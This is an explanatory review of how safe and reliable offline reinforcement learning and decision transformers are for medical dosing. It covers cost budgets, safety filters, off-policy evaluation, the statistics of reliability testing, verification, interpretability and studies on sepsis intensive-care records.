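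The resulting clones stayed within the limit on 12 of the 15 tasks, while CDT did so on five when its requested cost was set to the limit. On eight tasks with goals or buttons, CDT exceeded the limit even when Haroon and Fleming lowered the requested cost to a fifth of it. However, a clone can exceed the limit even when most of the episodes selected to train it do not. For a swimming robot, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were over the limit of 20, but the clone's average cost was 59.

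CDT itself became safe when Haroon and Fleming retrained it on the certified selections from the four tasks, staying within the budget in all 36 runs. With a looser certificate that allowed 40% of unsafe episodes, on each navigation task it exceeded the budget for at least one selection, while the plain clones mostly remained safe. Haroon and Fleming explain that a clone averages over its data, so the safe majority outweighs the rest. A return-conditioned model reproduces the behavior with the highest returns, which often comes from the unsafe episodes.

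Even 25% is far too loose for medicine, but the method certified almost nothing at 10% and nothing at 5%.

### Why a budget does not suit deaths

Like a good average return, an average cost within the budget can hide bad episodes. Haroon and Fleming also estimated that 22.4% of single episodes, pooled across the 15 tasks, exceeded the budget, although the average cost was within it on most tasks.

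This may be acceptable when the cost is temporary and accumulates gradually, as with hours of slightly low blood pressure, but not when a single event causes all the harm. Suppose a death costs 1 and everything else costs 0. The earlier policy that killed ten patients in 10,000 has an average cost of 0.001, so any budget of 0.001 or more allows it. Only a treatment that never kills anyone meets a budget of exactly 0, and for severely ill patients no such treatment may exist.

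The cost-to-go token makes the problem worse because a single patient's recorded cost is either 0 or 1, so a budget of 0.001 matches nobody in the log. If the user enters 1, the ideal model imitates the care given to patients who died. The only sensible request is 0, which is the same as conditioning on survival. When most patients survive, a model given that request treats patients almost as the doctors did, as the earlier example of a rare and a common treatment showed.

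Some episodes involve many people, such as a month on a ward or an air strike. A limit of five deaths could then be treated as a ceiling, so that the first five deaths carry no penalty. It could also be treated as a target to match, as in CDT's training, so that the model imitates episodes in which five people died. Neither is acceptable. A designer can instead apply the limit to warning signs that come before the harm, such as a dangerously fast infusion, but the protection then depends on how reliably those signs precede a death.

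### Rules and filters for single actions

Preventing some harms requires a rule about each action or about the order of events. *Temporal Logic Specification-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and Li, 2024) conditions the model on rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Such a rule might forbid raising an infusion twice within half an hour, or require treatment within an hour of a pressure below 55 mmHg. A total cost cannot express either rule exactly. But conditioning on a rule does not enforce it, because a learned network can still output an action that breaks it.

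A safety filter is a separate program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if necessary. The simplest kind is a maximum infusion rate built into the pump. It requires only the rate as input and would stop the tenfold dose that value-based methods may overrate, but not an ordinary dose that is lethal for an unusual patient.

More advanced filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the edge of danger. The filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action that ensures

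h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(present state),

where η is between 0 and 1. For a car following another, h could be the gap minus the distance needed to stop. If h is 10 metres and η is 0.2, the next state must leave at least 8 metres. As long as some available action meets this condition, h never becomes negative and the car stays safe. This is a limit on every state, which is much stronger than a limit on average cost.

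The filter therefore needs a correct description of what is dangerous, an accurate measurement of the current state, a prediction of what each action will do, and at least one safe action to fall back on. For a car, engineers can supply most of this from physics. For a vasopressor, the filter would have to predict how the particular patient's blood pressure and organs will respond, and a wrong prediction could make it block the dose the patient needs.

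Several groups try to learn safety filters from logs. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, 2025) learns a barrier function without a model of how the system responds, and trains it only on actions that the log supports. *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) uses logs of safe and unsafe episodes and adapts an idea from conservative Q-learning to discourage high safety scores for unfamiliar states. These filters reduce the need for expert knowledge, but they still depend on what the log covers, because a log with no collapses gives them no direct evidence of where the danger begins.

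A filter can also interfere with the policy it protects. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, note that a policy trained without knowledge of its filter can become too cautious once the filter is on. They instead apply the filter during training, and their humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with the filter off. A decision transformer trained on a fixed log gets no practice under the filter, so the filter's corrections may lead it into states that the log does not cover.

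## Can its reliability be established before it is used?

A hospital needs to know how often a policy will harm patients before the policy chooses its first dose. The safest way to estimate this is off-policy evaluation, which uses the log to predict how the policy would perform if it replaced the behaviour policy. The four main methods are importance sampling, fitted Q evaluation, doubly robust estimation and rollouts in a learned model.

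### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling gives more weight to logged episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. For n episodes, the estimated return of a policy π is

V(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢRᵢ, where wᵢ = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ).

Here Rᵢ is the return of episode i, β is the behaviour policy, and Π multiplies the ratios for all the steps in the episode.

When the user asked for a return of 1 and the model gambled, this method would have revealed the shortfall. Half the logged actions were gambles and the model always gambles, so each logged gamble has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each steady action has a weight of 0. One gamble in ten returned 1. The estimate is therefore 0.5 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.1, which is the model's true average return.

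Long episodes are much harder to evaluate. Suppose a policy recommends one dose at each of 15 steps, and clinicians chose that dose 70% of the time, independently at each step. The chance that a record matches the policy at every step is 0.7¹⁵, or about 0.5%, so only about 47 of 10,000 records match. Each of these has a weight of about 211, and the rest have a weight of zero.

Suppose a log covers 10,000 patients, each treated over 15 steps, and clinicians agreed with the policy 70% of the time at each step. About 47 records would be expected to match the policy throughout, and one more death among them would raise the estimated death rate by 2.1 percentage points. If the policy's true death rate were 10%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, compared with 0.3 in a trial of 10,000 patients. With 30 steps, the expected number of matching records would fall to 0.2.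 With 15 steps and 90% agreement, it would be about 2,060. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) also attributes high variance to long episodes and a large difference between the evaluated policy and the clinicians' policy. A decision transformer that stays close to the log is therefore easier to evaluate than a policy that departs from it, but it has less room to improve on the clinicians.

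Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. In this example, it gives the death rate among the 47 matching patients. Dividing this way lowers the variance and adds a small bias, but the estimate is still based on only those 47 patients.

The problem is clearest for rare harms. If none of the 47 patients died, both versions estimate a death rate of zero. But a policy that kills 6% of its patients has about a 5% chance of no deaths among 47, so the data cannot rule out a death rate that high at the usual 95% confidence level.

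The formula also needs β, which was not recorded, so an analyst has to estimate it. If the estimate is 65% at every step when the true value is 70%, the weights after 15 steps are about three times as large as they should be. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels an error that is the same for every patient, but not one that differs between kinds of patient. The result can also be wrong if the log omits something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. On the log that omitted how ill the patients were, importance sampling would estimate that 33% of patients would die if everyone had the high dose, when the true figure is 22.5%.

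### Estimates that use a value function

Fitted Q evaluation trains a network to predict the return that follows each action if the new policy makes all later decisions. The training target is

r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)),

where π(s′) is the policy's own choice in the next state. Because the policy is already fixed, this target contains no maximum over actions and avoids the overestimation that the maximum causes.

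Fitted Q evaluation can learn from every logged step, including steps in records that only partly match the policy's choices. On the small map, no traveller in the log went from A to C to G, so importance sampling has no record of that route to reweight. Fitted Q evaluation can still value the route by stitching together steps from different records, provided that how a traveller reached C does not matter. A decision transformer's choice depends on its recent history and remaining target return, so the evaluation network needs these as inputs too. With these inputs included, few logged steps will closely resemble one another.

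*Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (Abdul Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison in which fitted Q evaluation gave the most accurate and stable estimates under varying data conditions. However, the network returns an estimate even for a dose that nobody gave, whereas a count of 47 matching records at least shows how little evidence there is. If the developers also trained the policy to prefer actions with high estimated values, as in QT, the policy will tend to choose actions whose values are overestimated, and an evaluation network with similar errors will overestimate them too.

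Doubly robust estimates start from a value network and use importance sampling to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate from one record is

V̂(s) + [π(a | s) / β(a | s)] × (r − Q̂(s, a)),

where Q̂ is the network's prediction for the logged action and V̂ its prediction for the new policy. Suppose the network predicts that 90% of patients will survive with the recommended dose. Of 100 logged patients, 70 received that dose and 56 of them survived, seven fewer than predicted. The average estimate is

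0.90 + (1/100) × (1/0.7) × (56 − 63) = 0.80,

which matches the observed survival rate of 80%. If the network had predicted 80%, the correction would have been zero even with a wrong value for β. The estimate is therefore right if either the network or the estimated behaviour policy is right. Over many steps the correction again multiplies the ratios together, so a poor network brings back the high variance. A hidden cause such as severity can also make both parts wrong at once.

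### Simulated patients from the same records

The fourth approach tests the policy on simulated patients. Abdul Rahman and colleagues trained a second transformer to predict a patient's next state from earlier states and doses. Their decision transformer recommends a dose, the second transformer predicts the result, and the two alternate for a fixed number of steps. A program then calculates how ill the simulated patient is. Doctors can inspect the predicted course of treatment, which is more informative than a single average. Abdul Rahman and colleagues present this simulation as an approximation and also use the other three kinds of evaluation.

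Testing the policy in the simulator is circular because both learn from the same log. In the severity example, the policy can learn to avoid the helpful high dose, and the simulator predicts that this dose raises the death rate, which makes the policy's mistake look correct. The simulator is also prone to self-delusion, because it treats the policy's doses as evidence of how ill the patient is.

Building the simulator from separate records prevents it from repeating chance patterns in the policy's training data. The hidden cause can still bias it, because no part of the log records that cause. Records from a hospital with different treatment habits, or a simulator based on physiology, would provide a stronger check because their errors are less likely to match the policy's.

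Simulating more patients does not add evidence about rare events. If 10 of 10,000 logged patients collapsed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per 10,000. Simulating a million patients would measure the simulator's own collapse rate very precisely but would not narrow that range.

### Settings that developers chose by live testing

Good benchmark scores are also weaker evidence than they appear, because researchers often choose a method's settings by running many versions and reporting the best. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) use the term "online evaluation budget" for the number of policies that someone can test live. They calculated the best score to expect from testing that many policies, chosen at random from all those trained.

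On a simulated hopping robot, behaviour cloning scored 1,794 and conservative Q-learning scored 1,773 when only one policy could be tested live. With three policies, the scores were 2,179 and 2,072. Conservative Q-learning reached 2,832 only when 30 policies could be tested, a 60% gain that came from live testing alone. Someone who could test only a few policies would have done better with behaviour cloning. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found similar reversals in other robot tasks, and behaviour cloning was also competitive in finance and energy management when few policies could be tested.

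This comparison did not include decision transformers, which have an additional setting to tune, the target return. One network with ten possible target returns is effectively ten policies, and with three context lengths there are 30 to test. The choice can be critical, as it was in the braking experiment. A hospital could try to choose among the candidates by off-policy evaluation, but Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found that with few live tests, choosing at random could be about as good as the selection methods they tried.

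### How many trials without a failure

Suppose the developers fix every setting, then test the policy on n independent cases and see no failures. A policy with failure rate p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of passing such a test. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at 2,000 patients a year |
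|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,500 years |

If one failure occurs, the number of trials required in the last row rises to about 4.7 million. Counting every hourly dose as a trial does not help much, because the doses given to one patient are not independent. Retraining the model also produces a new policy, for which the old trials are only indirect evidence.

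Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues show in *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) what such a test can achieve under very good conditions. Their transformer, which is not conditioned on returns, imitates the optimal controller for 28 simulated systems, including pendulums, motors and robot arms, whose equations are known and linear. For each system, they used 200 runs to set a limit on how much the transformer's cost could exceed the optimum, then counted how often it broke that limit in 1,000 new runs. Three systems had no violations, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the violation rate, and the bounds for all 28 were below 3.1%.

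The certified limits on cost varied widely, from within 10% of the optimum for 20 systems to as much as 12 times the optimum for an inverted pendulum. The certificates also apply only to conditions like those in the test, where each physical parameter was within 10% of its usual value. A hospital could not calculate the excess cost because it does not know the equations that describe a patient or the best possible treatment. Haroon and Fleming's certificate does not require this knowledge, but it covers the training data and not the policy.

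Testing many settings weakens the evidence further. A policy that kills one patient in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a death. If developers test 20 such policies, there is a 64% chance that at least one will do so. They can correct for this by using a limit of 6/n instead of 3/n for each policy, which doubles the number of trials needed to establish the same limit. The same kind of correction raised the highest bound across the 28 simulated systems from 3.1% to 3.8%.

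### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before decision transformers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software for systems such as aircraft, where the required failure rate can be as low as one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000.

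Combining several programs does not avoid the problem. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 cases will fail together once in a million if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argued that establishing this independence would take the same impractical amount of testing. In medicine, independence is doubtful because two models trained on the same log are likely to fail on the same unusual patients.

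*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if engineers start with almost no knowledge of a system's failure rate and it then runs for some period without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. To justify much more confidence, engineers need strong evidence from outside the tests.

Evidence of reliability from before testing could include a simple design, a proof or a long record with a very similar system. Suppose engineers are initially 90% sure that a policy fails once in a million cases and think there is a 10% chance that it fails once in 1,000. After 3,000 trials without a failure, their confidence in the lower rate should rise to 99.4%. The trials have nearly ruled out the higher rate, but they provide almost no support for a rate of one in a million, because a policy that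 fails once in 100,000 cases would pass the same test 97% of the time. The one-in-a-million claim still depends on the earlier evidence, which is weak for a neural network trained on hospital records.

Staged use can add evidence while limiting the number of people at risk. In the first stage, the software only records its recommendations while doctors treat patients as usual. This reveals absurd doses and frequent disagreements with doctors, but not how the model's doses would have affected patients, because nobody receives them.

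In a second stage, doctors approve or reject each dose the model recommends. The outcomes are now real, but they depend on both the model and the doctors. If doctors reject one dose in 50, the results provide little evidence of what those rejected doses would have done. A randomised trial at this stage would also deal with hidden causes, because it assigns patients to model-guided care at random.

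The model might later act alone on small dose changes that a nurse can reverse. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, a system that has run without failure for some period has a 91% chance of running without failure for another tenth of that period, and a 50% chance of doing so for another full period. Small extensions are therefore safer, but evidence accumulates slowly. This approach assumes that people will notice a failure and that one failure is tolerable.

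### Warnings while the model is running

A policy that fails occasionally would be safer if it could signal when it was unreliable. Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* that an ordinary decision transformer does not estimate how reliable its recent history is as an input. They trained a separate network on the log to predict the next state and ran it alongside a decision transformer in a simulated maze. The network's prediction errors rose above their normal range as episodes went on and stayed high for long stretches. Gautam and colleagues report that this happened before returns fell, so the errors could serve as a warning.

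The paper's own model has three layers and predicts the next state as well as the action. It averages its last ten prediction errors and compares the result with a threshold, set so that 95% of such averages on held-out records do not exceed it. At each step it tries histories of 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps, rejects those with errors above the threshold, and uses a value function to choose among the actions from the rest. In a medium-sized maze it scored 66.1, compared with 8.2 for the ordinary decision transformer. The value function accounts for part of this gain, but when it chose among all four histories without the threshold, the longest stretch of high error was about eight times as long.

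On a hospital ward, the warning would come after the first bad dose, because the program can measure its error only after the patient responds. Shortening the history in response to the warning is also questionable for patients, for the same reason as in the elastic decision transformer. A better response would be to hand the decision to a doctor.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses errors on held-out cases to set limits for new ones. If the held-out and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, a new error will be within the 95% limit at least 95% of the time. That assumption fails once a policy acts, because its actions change the states that follow, so Gautam and colleagues do not claim this guarantee.

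*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses importance weights to approximately restore the assumption. The method gives a range for a policy's return, even if that policy did not produce the log, and its guarantee allows for errors in the weights. Gan, Lu and colleagues tested it on artificial problems and small benchmarks such as Mountain Car, where the state is only a position and a speed.

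Even when exchangeability holds, conformal prediction needs about as much data as direct testing for rare events. It sets its error limit at one of the errors measured on held-out cases, so guaranteeing that new cases exceed a finite limit at most once in a million requires at least 999,999 held-out cases. The guarantee also holds only on average over all patients, and errors may exceed the limit much more often in an unusual group.

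### Proofs about every input

Formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a specified range. For example, it could prove that no combination of measurements in that range makes a model recommend more than a certain dose. A successful proof rules out even rare exceptions within the range, which testing cannot do.

The size of the network is a serious obstacle. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the problems that competing verification programs had to attempt. They include these networks:

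| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor's controller | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Camera-based aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 |
| A large image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

The two vision transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them because transformers are hard to verify. A decision transformer with three layers and embeddings of 128 numbers has about 590,000 parameters in those layers, roughly eight times as many as the vision transformers.

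The range of inputs a proof must cover matters as much as the size. For the vision transformers, the task was to prove that an image keeps its label when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range. A useful proof about dosing would have to cover all plausible patients, with every measurement free to vary widely. A model that takes 20 measurements, one dose and one target return at each of 20 steps has 440 inputs.

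Proofs about whole episodes are harder still because each action affects the next input. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) explains that checking a T-step episode at once requires T copies of the network, which can make the problem intractable. The alternative is to calculate, a few steps at a time, the set of states the system could reach. This is often more manageable, but errors accumulate and the calculated set can become much too large. Like safety filters, both approaches need a reliable description of how the system responds to each action, and nobody has one for a patient.

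Bin Mohaya and colleagues also prove that their transformer keeps a system within a safe region under certain conditions. They do not calculate the constants needed to apply this result to their 28 systems, so their practical evidence comes from the test runs. A limit built into the pump protects against exceeding a maximum dose as well as a proof about the network would, and it is much easier to check.

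### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a network produces its outputs, which might reveal faults that tests miss. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Joseph Bloom studied a three-layer decision transformer on a task where an agent starts next to a key or a ball, walks down a corridor and earns a reward for going to the matching object at the end. The agent usually goes to the matching object when the target return is 0.9, but it goes to the other one when the target is 0. Bloom described this behaviour in detail but had not yet worked out the internal steps that produced it.

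A follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, identified part of the mechanism. It found a direction in the network's input embeddings that separates keys from balls at the positions where the first object can appear. The paper used this direction to predict that, when the first object was a key, adding two balls at particular positions would make the model act as if it had been a ball. In most cases, adding the balls had 80% to 90% of the effect of replacing the key with a ball. It also worked on a second model trained on the same data. The altered scenes did not occur in the training data, so tests on similar data would have missed the fault.

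This is good evidence that inspection can find hidden weaknesses. But the corridor task has only four variations, and the follow-up did not establish how the network uses the target return or combines its inputs into a decision. A hospital model would have far more inputs and no simple correct answer to check against.

*Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines decision transformers that start from the weights of GPT-2, a language model. Some of their attention heads, which control how much the model uses each input, give almost all their weight to the latest one. The same three of the 12 heads listed had this property before and after further training on control tasks. Zhao and colleagues prove that it persists for a limited number of training steps, which depends on the learning rate. These models did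 well on walking robots, where the latest state is usually enough, but worse than an ordinary decision transformer in mazes that require a longer memory. A hospital could check for such heads before using a model, because one that relies on them may overlook earlier events.

*Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) reports that tools for this work are still scarce. It gives each part of an action its own token so that researchers can see which parts receive attention. However, Abdul Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that attention weights are only a noisy guide to which inputs matter, and they instead use a method that traces information through the layers. A doctor could use the resulting map to notice that a recommended dose depends on an irrelevant measurement, but the dose may be unsafe even if the map highlights sensible measurements.

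## What have studies on intensive-care records shown?

Much of the research that uses hospital records to learn how to treat patients is about sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Yu and Huang cite an estimate of 11 million sepsis-related deaths in 2017, almost a fifth of all deaths worldwide. Doctors treat falling blood pressure with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, but often disagree about how much of each to give.

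### The sepsis task

Most of these studies use MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, two versions of a public database of intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston. Researchers typically divide each stay into four-hour steps and sort the doses of each of the two drugs into five levels, from none to very high, which gives 25 possible actions. The reward is either survival, recorded once at the end, or the change in a severity score from one step to the next. Survival matters most, but a severity score gives feedback at every step. Yu and Huang note, however, that a short-term improvement in such indicators does not necessarily mean that the patient will live.

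Researchers usually average all the measurements within each four-hour step, so the log may not show whether a patient's blood pressure fell before or after a dose.

The AI Clinician, published in 2018, made this task well known. It sorted patients' conditions into clusters and used a value-based method to choose doses for each cluster. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a demonstration that reinforcement learning can make useful recommendations from intensive-care data. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that such models could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

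Critics objected to the long time steps, the assumptions about how patients' conditions change, and the difficulty of interpreting the recommendations. In *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) responded with one-hour steps and a method that estimates the whole range of possible returns. They report a recovery rate more than 3% higher than the clinicians'. But this result comes from retrospective data and a simulator built from the same database, and no patient received the treatments the method recommended.

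### The Medical Decision Transformer

Abdul Rahman and colleagues trained a decision transformer for this task, the Medical Decision Transformer (MeDT), on records from 19,633 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, 9% of whom died. The return token is +1 for patients who survived and −1 for those who died, and it stays constant throughout each patient's stay. When the trained model is used, the token is always set to +1.

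MeDT also receives a target for the patient's severity score four hours later, and a doctor can change this target at every step. The score, SAPS II, adds up points for abnormal measurements. MeDT receives it in seven parts, six for organ systems such as the kidneys and liver and one for everything else. In training, the targets are the scores that the patient actually had at the next step. A doctor could therefore ask for better kidney function in the next four hours, which is easier to judge than a target return.

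However, a patient's score can improve for reasons unrelated to the dose. Patients who are about to recover may need little of either drug, so asking the model for a better score could lead it to withhold treatment. MeDT recommended less fluid than the clinicians on average, and it chose zero doses of both drugs more often. Abdul Rahman and colleagues did not test whether the requested score caused these differences.

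They compared the methods on patients simulated by a second transformer. Each simulation was limited to ten steps, or 40 hours, because prediction errors accumulate over longer periods. For MeDT, the program lowered the requested severity a little at each step. The table gives the average final SAPS II score (lower is better) for all patients and by initial severity.

| Method | All patients | Low severity | Middle | High severity |
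|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeDT | 40.31 | 40.05 | 40.40 | 40.35 |
| Decision transformer | 40.38 | 40.16 | 40.49 | 40.06 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 40.42 | 40.18 | 40.59 | 41.03 |
| Behaviour cloning | 40.50 | 40.33 | 40.56 | 40.29 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 42.10 | 41.78 | 42.38 | 41.59 |
| Double deep Q-network | 43.47 | 43.08 | 43.64 | 43.29 |
| Neural fitted Q-iteration | 44.21 | 43.26 | 44.85 | 45.13 |

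MeDT has the best overall score, but it beats behaviour cloning by only 0.19 points on SAPS II, a scale that runs from 0 to 163. It beats the plain decision transformer by 0.07, with a standard error of 0.03 on each score. The comparison also favours MeDT, because the test measures SAPS II and only MeDT was conditioned on lower SAPS II scores. The plain decision transformer did better for the sickest patients. Abdul Rahman and colleagues suspect that MeDT needs more data, and it also did worse than the plain decision transformer when they trained both on half the records.

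Comparing the columns reveals a problem with the simulation itself. Under MeDT, patients who began with high severity end at 40.35 and those who began with low severity end at 40.05. Real patients who start much sicker would usually still be sicker 40 hours later. The predictor seems to move every patient's severity towards the average, which would hide most of the difference between good and bad treatment.

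Among the other evaluation methods, fitted Q evaluation and a weighted doubly robust estimate ranked MeDT first, while weighted importance sampling ranked conservative Q-learning first. The estimates for MeDT and the plain decision transformer varied less than the others. Abdul Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but estimates also vary less for any policy that resembles the doctors'.

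MeDT's treatment choices resemble the doctors', as expected from return conditioning when most patients survive. For a patient with a 91% chance of survival, conditioning on survival can make a treatment at most 1/0.91, or 1.10, times as likely as the doctors made it, compared with up to twice as likely for a patient with a 50% chance. Consistent with this, the plain decision transformer improved on behaviour cloning by 0.18 points for patients who had actually died, but by only 0.09 for those who had survived.

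### ClinSDT

*ClinSDT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the decision transformer text descriptions of the patient as well as measurements. At each step, fixed rules turn the patient's data into three short texts, which describe the overall condition, the response to the last treatment and the current risks. One example reads "Severe sepsis with cardiovascular and renal involvement; mechanically ventilated; high acuity." A small language model converts each text into a vector, and the decision transformer receives the three vectors as extra tokens. The language model never recommends a treatment. The rules use only structured data, so the texts include no information from doctors' notes.

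The reward at each step is the fall in SAPS II. Training has two stages. The model first learns to predict the doctors' doses, while a separate network, the forecaster, learns to predict the next state and the change in SAPS II. The second stage then looks for better doses:

1. It considers every combination within two levels of the doctor's dose of each drug, as well as the model's own choice.
2. It discards combinations for which the forecaster is too uncertain.
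3. It selects the one with the lowest predicted SAPS II at the next step.
4. If that prediction is better than the one for the doctor's dose, it trains the model to choose the selected combination.

This search covers at least 9 of the 25 dose combinations on a 5 by 5 grid, and all 25 if the doctor chose the middle level of both drugs, though Wu and colleagues describe it as conservative. Selecting the best of many predictions favours those that are too optimistic, as taking the maximum does in value-based methods. The uncertainty filter may remove some of these errors, but not those in predictions with low estimated uncertainty. The search also uses predictions for only the next four hours, so it can select a dose that raises blood pressure now but damages the kidneys later.

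The table shows the average predicted improvement in SAPS II over 20 and 40 hours. Higher is better, and negative numbers mean that patients got worse.

| Method | MIMIC-III, 20 h | MIMIC-III, 40 h | MIMIC-IV, 20 h | MIMIC-IV, 40 h | MIMIC-IV, sickest group, 40 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinSDT | 1.36 | 8.75 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.57 | 2.94 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 1.97 |
| Decision transformer | 0.30 | 1.72 | 0.23 | −0.43 | 2.48 |
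| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −0.35 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 2.59 |
| Behaviour cloning | −0.59 | −0.22 | −0.26 | −0.79 | 0.34 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −1.14 | −1.28 | −0.46 | −1.65 | −1.23 |

ClinSDT had the best average in all four comparisons. Its lead was large on MIMIC-III but less than a point on MIMIC-IV, where three other methods did better for the sickest patients.

### A target taken from the patient's future

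These scores are weak evidence, mainly because of how Wu and colleagues set the target return. For each test patient, they gave ClinSDT and the plain decision transformer the total improvement that the patient actually went on to have. No doctor could know this number when treatment begins. The other methods did not receive it, so the comparison is uneven.

The test also does not show what happens when a doctor sets a good outcome as the target, because the target was deterioration if the patient had deteriorated in reality. The target stayed fixed for the whole simulation, whereas a decision transformer normally subtracts each reward from the target as the reward arrives.

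The second weakness is that each method's score comes from its own forecaster, which changed during the second stage of training. A method can therefore score well because it chooses better doses or because its forecaster predicts better outcomes for the same doses. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the scores as specific to each method, not as units of clinical benefit.

For the least sick patients in MIMIC-III, ClinSDT's forecaster predicts that SAPS II will be 1.4 points worse after 20 hours but 10.8 points better after 40. Such a sudden recovery is implausible, even though the 20-hour and 40-hour groups may not contain exactly the same patients. Removing any one of the three texts reduced the 40-hour improvement from 8.75 to between 0.84 and 1.37, yet removing all three reduced it slightly less, to 1.53. These erratic results suggest that small changes in training have a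 large effect on the forecaster.

The severity scores in Wu and colleagues' study also look wrong. The average starting score in their MIMIC-III test group is 81.8, and the standard SAPS II formula predicts that more than 90% of patients with that score will die. In Abdul Rahman and colleagues' study, which used the same database, only 9% of patients died and the simulated scores were around 40.

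Importance sampling could not reliably evaluate ClinSDT with these records because too few patients' treatment would match its choices at every step. Its top choice matched the doctor's combination of doses 47% of the time. If agreement were independent from step to step, about one in 1,900 records would match at all ten steps, or about one of the 1,966 patients in the 40-hour MIMIC-III test. A fairer simulation would use the same forecaster for every method, train it on another hospital's records, and give every patient a target that a doctor could have chosen.

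### Treatments that doctors rarely gave

Any simulator built from these records has to make assumptions about the effects of rare treatments. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) measured how much this matters in ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark based on MIMIC-III. The benchmark has 713 patient conditions and 25 treatments, which makes 17,825 combinations, but only 2,238 occurred often enough for the benchmark's makers to estimate what happens next.

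By default, the benchmark assumes that a rare treatment works as well as the average of the common treatments for the same condition. Users can instead set the software to assume that every rare treatment kills the patient. Alif and colleagues also calculated the highest survival rate consistent with the records if rare treatments were beneficial.

| Policy | Rare treatments are fatal | Rare treatments are average | Highest possible |
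|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, common treatments only | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 76.2% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Clinicians | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random treatment | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

Under the default assumption, choosing treatments at random is almost as good as what the clinicians did. This implausible conclusion comes from the assumption, not from the records. Alif and colleagues call one policy better than another only if its lowest possible survival rate exceeds the other's highest. When they compared pairs of learned policies in which at least one used rare treatments, they could determine which was better from the records alone in 6.6% of the comparisons.

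The same gaps affect decision transformers, which were not among the methods tested. Imitating clinicians does not avoid the problem either, because their policy uses at least one rare treatment in 48% of simulated stays. A model could avoid rare treatments, but an unusual patient may need one.

### Warning against treatments

Intensive-care records may show which treatments are dangerous even if they cannot show which is best. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for identifying dead ends, which are states from which the patient will die whatever anyone does. The method warns doctors about treatments that are likely to lead to a dead end, but does not choose a treatment.

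It trains a value network with a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. With no discounting, the best achievable value Q(s, a) is then minus the lowest possible probability of death after treatment a. A policy is what Fatemi and colleagues call secure if it satisfies

π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a).

If at least 80% of patients will die after a treatment even with the best care, a secure policy chooses it at most 20% of the time. A second network, with a reward of +1 for recovery, must confirm each warning.

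The theory defines a dead end as a state from which death is certain, but the networks are too inaccurate to apply that standard. The method therefore raises a red flag, its strictest warning, when the estimated risk of death is at least 25% and the estimated chance of recovery is at most 75%. To assess a patient's state rather than a single treatment, it uses the median estimate over all 25 treatments.

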